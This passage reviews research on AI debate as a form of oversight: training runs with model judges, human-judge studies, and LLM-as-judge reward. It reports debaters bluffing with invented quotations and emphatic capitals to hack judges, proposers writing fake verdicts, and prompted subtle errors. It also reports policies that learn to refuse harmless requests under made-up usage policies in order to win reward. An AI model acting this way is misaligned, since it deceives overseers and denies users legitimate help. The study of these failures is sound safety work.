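The weakened judge under ABA made more mistakes than the normal judge under AB, yet the two proposers reached similar accuracy. The two judges' MCC declined at the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more than the level of MCC for keeping accuracy high, although a lower level slows training.

An invented example shows how this could work. The proposer learns from the difference between the share of correct answers the judge approves and the share of wrong answers it approves.

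| Judge | Gap at the start | Gap after 1,000 steps | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at first, declines quickly | 40 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| Worse at first, declines slowly | 25 points | 20 points | 22.5 points |

If both gaps shrink steadily, the second judge gives slightly more useful feedback over the whole run. Its feedback can also remain useful after step 1,000, when the first judge no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and may soon start to favour wrong ones.

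For now, the suggestion rests on comparing a few curves from runs that differed in both judge and protocol. A cleaner test would reverse a fixed share of the normal judge's votes at random. This would lower its MCC from the start without giving the proposer a new weakness to exploit.

### Bluffs, capital letters and better first answers

The players' speeches were less encouraging than the accuracy figures. Under plain RLAIF, the proposer again included statements of the judge's opinion in its solutions, such as "The judge is convinced", and the weakened judge echoed the proposer's reasoning.

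Under AB, the critic mainly bluffed. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. These bluffs easily swayed the weakened judge. The normal judge had usually worked through the algebra and rejected them. The critic's valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes.

Adding a rebuttal did not make the critic more honest. The proposer answered in the same style, with bold text, capitals and accusations against the critic. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details, and the proposer's first solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favour of extra turns, but admit that neither the critiques nor the rebuttals were what they had hoped for.

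They do not explain why such poor rebuttals helped. Even a weak judge may be able to check an invented quotation once the proposer denies having written it, because the solution is in the transcript. A proposer defending a real mistake has no equally simple reply. Or emphatic language from both sides may cancel out, leaving the judge with only the mathematics to rely on.

The one published ABA transcript doesn't settle the question. The problem gives y = ¾x and xʸ = yˣ and asks about the sum x + y. The proposer correctly found x = (4/3)⁴ and y = (4/3)³ and checked them by substitution. The critic named no error and only urged the judge to look carefully at a derivative the proposer had used. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and the criticism baseless, and the judge upheld the answer in four short sentences.

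Kenton and colleagues present this as a rebuttal that helped the judge reach the right verdict, but there was no false claim to correct, and the judge might have upheld the answer anyway. Giving the judge the same transcripts with and without the rebuttal would show how often it changes the verdict. That comparison would not measure the whole benefit in training, because a critic that expects a reply may also learn to write different critiques.

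### How the critic came to dominate

The critic has an advantage even when its arguments are poor. The proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any objection, while the critic can read it before choosing what to attack. Kenton and colleagues say in their blog post that this is partly how debate should work, because it forces the proposer to make an overwhelmingly convincing case from the start.

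In preliminary runs, however, the critic's advantage was too great. With no length limit, its critiques became much longer. It soon won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Because the judge rejected nearly every answer, its verdicts probably gave the proposer little to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues blame verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to prefer longer texts whatever their quality. The bias is common but not universal. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five model judges on pairs of answers in which one was longer. Three of them, labelled Pro, Llama and Flash, favoured answers lengthened with filler, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the longer answer was more complete, all five usually chose it. A critic might therefore gain much less from length with some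 judges than with others, though judging a long critique differs somewhat from choosing between two answers.

### What the word limits cost

To restore the balance, Kenton and colleagues limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The prompt stated the limit, and each word over it increased the penalty. The limit did not apply to the players' hidden reasoning.

The size of the length penalty matters because the critic can accept it in exchange for more votes. With eight votes per transcript, winning one more vote adds 0.125 to the reward. If the penalty were 0.001 per extra word, a critic could write up to 125 extra words to win that vote without losing reward. At 0.01 per word, the limit would be 12. These penalties are invented, but they show that under a weak one, a critic could still gain reward by writing more.

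All three limits stabilised training and led to similar peak accuracy. With the 150-word limit, the critic was more aggressive, used more bold and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. The experiments do not show how far the limit could rise above 150 words before accuracy collapsed.

The limits did not apply to the proposer's first solution. If the judge favours length, limiting only the critic biases the judge somewhat towards the proposer. This may have been a useful correction for this judge, but a different judge could need a different limit. A developer without an answer key would find it hard to choose one.

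A short critique can also leave the judge to prove the critic's claims. The critic's successful objection about the minimum of E, described in the previous section, stated without proof that an equation had only one real solution. The normal judge supplied the missing algebra in an evaluation many times longer than the critique. A judge limited to fifty words could not have done so, and would struggle to tell a true claim without a proof from a bluff. The limit on the critique's length may therefore do the most damage when the judge most needs a full explanation.

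Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest looking for stronger judges, or for protocols that allow longer exchanges without making the judge easier to exploit. In principle, more turns could make up for shorter speeches. Irving and colleagues designed debate so that each speech deals with a single point. A critic with 100 words per turn could assert a flaw first and justify it when challenged. ABA doesn't allow this because the critic speaks only once.

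### Whether the critic's honesty matters

The blog post's defence of dishonest critics is that only the proposer's first answer has to be right. The results with the weakened judge lend this defence some support, since first answers improved even though the critic was bluffing.

A critic rewarded for every rejection also avoids endorsing wrong answers, a common failure of untrained critics. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where the critic could agree, wrong answers that it endorsed made up 7% to 20% of all answers. These endorsements were more common than false objections for every pair of models. A critic that never endorses an answer can't reassure the judge about a wrong one, though it may still attack the wrong part of it.

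But the defence works only if lies do less damage to correct answers than true objections do to wrong ones. Suppose a problem has a difficult correct solution and a simple wrong one. The critic can raise a convincing but false objection to the correct solution, so the judge approves that solution 40% of the time. The critic's true objection to the wrong solution is too subtle to explain in 100 words, so the judge approves the wrong solution 50% of the time. Training then pushes the proposer towards the wrong solution.

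Even when correct answers earn more reward on average, the proposer can learn from the critic's lies to avoid solutions that are easy to misrepresent. It might choose a long, familiar method over a shorter one that relies on an unusual step. That would not matter for the final answer to a competition problem, but it could make a model worse at work where the best approach is unfamiliar.

Keeping only the first answer also has a drawback. The proposer and the critic share the same weights, so rewarding the critic for inventing quotations also trains the model that the developer will later deploy. Discarding the critic's speeches does not remove what the model learned from writing them. Kenton and colleagues warn that a coding agent rewarded for getting round its tests could develop a broader tendency to think that the ends justify the means. They do not report whether practice at bluffing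 had any such effect outside the critic's role. The first solutions showed no sign of it, but these were solutions to mathematics problems. Giving the two players separate weights would reduce the risk but require twice the memory.

Kenton and colleagues report that the critic often demanded a verdict in capital letters and called a flaw catastrophic and irrefutable, rather than arguing like a diligent defence attorney. They describe this as judge hacking and say it doesn't inspire confidence.

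A different reward could make lying less attractive. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a debate in which a judgement gives the winner 1 point and takes 2 from the loser, and a player can concede instead of continuing. If conceding carries no further penalty, a false objection is worth making only if its chance of success, p, is above two thirds, so that p − 2(1 − p) > 0. Under Kenton and colleagues' rule, a critic facing a correct answer gains from any chance of success. In the proposed game, honesty is an equilibrium if the debate is likely enough to continue, because the opponent can then expose a false argument, though there may be other, less honest equilibria. Kenton and colleagues' failed attempt to allow draws also suggests that an easy way to stop arguing doesn't guarantee better training.

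All of this assumes that the players compete. Kenton and colleagues point out that two models that already shared a hidden aim could collude to fool the judge. Their approach relies on starting with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, then training them in a way that discourages it.

### Players told to mislead the judge

Kenton and colleagues also ran training in which they prompted for bad behaviour. In one prompt, they told the proposer to solve the problem correctly in its hidden reasoning, then add a single subtle mistake, such as a wrong sign, that changed the final answer. In another, they told the critic to make the judge reach the wrong verdict by attacking correct answers and defending wrong ones. They left the judge's instructions unchanged.

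At first, the proposer followed its instructions, but clumsily. It left out steps or jumped to answers that did not follow, and once wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In a transcript from 5% of the way through training, it had to find the smallest positive integer n for which n and the whole-number parts of its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different. Its method found no solution, but the proposer gave 1,024 as the answer.

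The normal judge only narrowly rejected this, and the way it did so suggests that even its correct verdicts can come from unreliable reasoning. It first miscalculated the eighth root, then asserted that 1,024 was the known answer to a competition problem. It then recalculated and found that the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2. The correct answer is 4,096.

As training went on, the proposer stopped following the prompt and solved the problems instead. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a normally prompted proposer under the same protocol. Kenton and colleagues think ignoring the prompt was an easier way to win than making wrong answers convincing.

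This happened under plain RLAIF as well as under debate, so it did not require a critic. Without a critic, the proposer later hacked the judge, while debate again kept the judge more reliable. With the weakened judge and no critic, hacking developed more slowly than usual. The proposer spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the prompt, and by then its rewards were already high, so it had less to gain from hacking.

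Early on, a critic told to mislead gave vague critiques, and it often missed obvious errors or accepted faulty mathematics. With the weakened judge, it later claimed to find arithmetic mistakes and other flaws that did not exist, and training did not correct this. The judge believed many of these claims and became less accurate, but the proposer still reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate.

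The contrast arises because training removed only the misbehaviour that lowered reward. A proposer told to give wrong answers loses reward by obeying, provided the judge notices often enough. A critic earns more whenever the judge rejects an answer, so it gains reward by obeying its instruction to attack correct answers and loses reward only by obeying its instruction to defend wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a relatively mild stress test. Their model needed only practice to solve these problems, and it could improve its reward by ignoring a paragraph of text. A harmful tendency that earlier training had built into the weights might be harder to remove, and they left testing this to future work.

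### A critic trained on the true answers

In the main debate runs, the critic's reward stopped rising fairly early. It might have lacked the ability to recognise more errors, or it might have recognised them without being able to persuade the judge. To find out, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer, using solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained only the critic. This time, they used the answer key to calculate its reward in two different ways:

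- In the first version, the critic acted as a judge and earned a reward for correctly deciding whether to support or oppose the solution.
- In the second, it earned a reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading its speech. It therefore had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

The critic learned the first task reasonably well, including on new problems, but improved only slowly at the second. It could evidently learn to recognise wrong answers, so a lack of that ability probably wasn't the main obstacle to better critiques. However, the two rewards measure different things, and Kenton and colleagues caution against comparing their levels directly.

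They suggest that the judge may have been too stubborn or its votes too noisy. A stubborn judge gives the same verdict whatever the critic writes, so good and bad critiques earn the same reward. Noisy votes hide small improvements. If a judge is equally likely to vote either way, the share of eight votes for one side has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. If a better critique raised the chance of a correct vote by 5 points, it would take about 100 eight-vote trials of each version to distinguish the improvement from luck.

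Neither explanation is specific to true arguments, since a stubborn or noisy judge should also make it harder to learn to deceive. Yet without word limits, the critic had learned to win almost every debate, probably because length and emphasis carry over between problems more easily than true objections do. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that persuading the judge of the truth appears considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. They conclude that this limits how much debate can achieve.

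## 2026: Human judges and questions without an answer key

The training results from summer 2026 come from mathematics problems with a language model as judge. Irving and colleagues designed debate for human judges, and developers most need help with work that has no answer key. There is less evidence on human judges and on questions without an answer key, and almost all of it comes from tests of models that were not trained to debate.

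The main recent study of human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2026. They collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from models.

### Claims that few people know about

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false statement was that the government only supported exploratory research and later gave up on the idea.

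Each false statement fitted a broader mistaken belief, in this case that nobody had managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with the correct broad belief and half with the mistaken one. Carro and colleagues could therefore see whether a debate corrected mistaken judges and whether it misled those who had been right. A typical session had three steps:

1. The participant chose the statement that seemed true and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100.
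2. The participant read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement. Each copy made three speeches of at most 100 words.
3. The participant chose again and gave a new confidence score.

The debaters wrote at the same time in each round, so neither had the last word. Carro and colleagues chose this design because their earlier work suggested that judges can favour the second speaker. For comparison, other participants questioned a single copy of Claude that had been assigned an answer to argue for. Most of the hidden-text studies used this weak form of consultancy.

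Every debate had three rounds, and the judges gave no verdicts between rounds. The study therefore measures the effect of a whole debate and can't show whether the second and third rounds helped.

### A gain from a low start

The p-values below include a correction for multiple comparisons.

| What the judges read | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
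| Debate, with a final question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

The paper's main result, in the first row, is a gain of 16 points. But this group started almost 9 points below chance, which left it more room to gain. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 after it. If the low start was partly bad luck, accuracy could have risen somewhat without any learning, because guessers who change their minds at random drift back towards 50%. The final score is also not clearly better than chance (p ≈ 0.18).

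Members of the two discussion groups read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it, so all three groups can be pooled. Among the resulting 324 judges, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. This gain of 10 points is smaller than the main result but more credible, because the starting accuracy is close to 50% and the sample is larger.

The advantage over consultancy is less certain. The judges finished 9 points higher after a debate than after a consultancy, but with groups of 92 and 80 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +24 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, a study would need roughly 490 judges per format, which is almost as many as Carro and colleagues had in total. Carro and colleagues did find that consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate.

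Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit of a debate carries over to related claims, since accuracy was about the same whether the final question repeated the debated claim or was about another claim on the same topic. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the debate could have had almost no benefit for related claims.

Judges were right more often when they were confident. In the groups that read a debate, either alone or before a discussion with other people, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75.0% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident, so a developer who rewarded a model only on these would discard nearly three quarters of the labels. A quarter of the remaining labels would still be wrong, and training would reward debaters for making judges confident, whether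 or not the verdicts were correct.

### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues reanalysed the human verdicts as votes by small groups. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy for human judges under any protocol.

Most of this gain of nearly 20 points came from reading the debate, after which individual judges were right about 61% of the time. Voting then amplified the gain, because raising the accuracy of each of three independent judges from 47% to 61% raises the majority's from about 46% to about 66%. The observed 62.5% and 65.3% are close to that figure. These results support Voudouris's proposal for juries, but juries were only a few points more accurate than a single judge.

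Discussion did not help. Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. People who discussed the question with two models, one defending each statement, improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, but that gain could easily be due to chance.

### Model judges that already knew most answers

Carro and colleagues had models judge the same debates. They tested each judge with no instructions about its beliefs, and again with a general belief about the topic written into its prompt. This belief was true in half of the cases and false in the rest.

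| Judge | No belief given: before | After debate | Belief given: before | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |

When judges weren't given a belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell 6 points, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068), but it fell about 8 points after consultancy, so debate wasn't especially harmful to it. Gemma 3, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, had the clearest drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

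The larger models had probably learned most of these facts in training, so a debate could give them little new information, but a persuasive false case could still mislead them. Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This also fits the earlier studies, in which model judges gained most when they could not see the text.

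The contrast between people and models in the paper's title therefore partly reflects the fact that the model judges already knew the answers and the human judges did not. The study is also a weaker test of oversight because several of the judges were not much less capable than the debaters. A fairer comparison would use claims that neither the people nor the models could know in advance.

The statements add some uncertainty, because Carro and colleagues wrote them from sources such as NASA but did not have experts check them. For example, they count as true the general belief that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which a biologist might dispute depending on what counts as an organ.

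### Correcting a mistaken belief

Debate had different effects on models with false beliefs in their prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. For Claude Sonnet 4, reading both sides strengthened whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one.

These figures may be weak evidence about persuasion. The judge model had instructions both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise its view if the debate gave strong reasons. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a model that kept a false belief may simply have given more weight to the first instruction.

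Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had studied prior beliefs a year earlier in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They grouped human and model judges by whether their views were mainstream or sceptical, and used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people already have firm opinions. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose less familiar subjects, where beliefs are weaker and a good argument should have more effect. Carro and colleagues' human judges gained more from debate than Rahman and colleagues' judges, but they also started from lower accuracy, so weaker beliefs may not explain the larger gain.

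The two studies disagree more about model judges. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy, and that models with assigned personas judged better than both people and models without personas. In the later study, debate did not beat consultancy when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, and models with assigned beliefs judged about as accurately as people. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies' prompts may have overridden the models' knowledge to different degrees. If so, neither study gives a general estimate of how well a misinformed model would judge a debate.

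### More judges of the same kind

Carro and colleagues also formed panels of three or seven models. Most members had the true belief in their prompts in half the panels and the false one in the other half, so a panel that voted with its starting beliefs would be right half the time. After a debate, votes by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 53.8% of the time, or 55.3% when weighted by confidence. Neither figure was significantly higher than before the debate, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

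When the panels of three had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the loss came from panels whose majority had started with the true belief. Their accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 81.9%. In the panels of three copies, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it in only 17.7%.

Panels of different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, and a minority with the right answer was less likely to switch to the majority's answer than a minority with the wrong one. But the members of these panels also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

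This suggests that replacing one frozen judge with several copies during training would use much more compute for little gain in accuracy. A mixed panel might be harder to fool, although some wrong answers in the school-mathematics experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* convinced judges from three model families.

### Ordinary AI feedback on open-ended requests

Carro and colleagues' questions still had right answers. For a request such as writing a story, there is no key, and researchers need some other way to tell whether training has improved the model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, borrowed the design that Gao and colleagues had used to measure over-optimisation. They treated the scores of a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the truth and then proceeded as follows:

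1. The strong model scored answers to a wide range of user requests from 0 to 9.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate those scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.
3. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training a policy with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. The strong model scored the trained policy's answers to 1,000 held-out requests.

After their own training, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how well they agreed with the strong model, but they still differed sharply as sources of reward. Policies trained on judges without reasoning showed the usual over-optimisation, and even detailed grading criteria written by the strong model did not fix this. Policies trained on reasoning judges received very high scores from the strong model as well, which looks like a complete success by the standard measure.

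But the answers showed that the policies had learned to refuse the request by citing a usage policy they had invented to cover it, and then to add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule and special formatting to the judge's prompt to guard against manipulative answers, but these did not prevent this.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares models' answers. In its creative-writing section, a policy trained from Llama 3.1 8B won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. It ranked above much stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, by telling the judge why the user's request should not be fulfilled.

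The trick resembles the fake verdicts that Kenton and colleagues saw under plain RLAIF, since in both cases the policy wrote favourable reviews of its own work. The answer key exposed the problem in mathematics, but here the judge was checked against another model, and the trick worked on that model too. A developer who checked a weak judge against a stronger one would have seen both scores rise and kept training.

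### No debate-trained counterpart

No published experiment appears to have trained a model by debate on open-ended requests like these, so it is unknown whether a critic would have prevented the trick. The trick looks easy to expose, because a critic could point out that the request was harmless and that the policy was invented. The judge could check the first claim by rereading the request.

Other failures would be harder for a critic to expose. A critic can't truthfully fault the answer in a correct solution to a mathematics problem, but it can find a weak sentence or an unoriginal idea in almost any story. If it were rewarded for every point a story loses, it could attack good and bad writing equally well without lying. The policy would learn only if these attacks lowered the scores of bad writing more than those of good writing. Researchers would also need reliable human ratings to tell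 whether it had learned.

In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) tested model judges on checking research for sabotage and found little or no benefit from debate over a single judge.

### Disagreement about much stronger systems

Even good results with current models might not hold for systems far more capable than their judges. At a conference in August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, and Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 debate proposal, argued for 90 minutes about oversight of such systems. In his opening position, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky expects superalignment, the task of ensuring that systems much more capable than people act as intended, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions" or any close to them. Irving, now chief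 scientist at the organisation Resolution, strongly disagreed in his.

These positions concern alignment as a whole and do not depend on any one experiment, but they affect how much one can conclude from the experiments. If Yudkowsky is right, a protocol could keep a weak judge reliable on competition mathematics and still fail, or go unused, when the stakes are highest. If the task is achievable, results on current models are useful mainly for finding which protocols fail and why.

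In a separate online comment, Irving wrote that follow-up experiments on scalable oversight, with or without debate, had too little statistical power to detect the problem of obfuscated arguments. He hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to expose it. He also noted that a debate protocol's guarantee can depend on the first player knowing how to answer the claims that come up, and experiments on easy questions cannot establish this for hard ones.

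In Carro and colleagues' debates, each side had at most 300 words to defend one short factual statement. A dishonest debater had no room to hide a flaw in a long chain of reasoning, as was possible in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, and nobody had trained the debaters to try. The gain for human judges is therefore evidence about short factual disputes. It does not show how well people would judge long arguments from a model trained to win.
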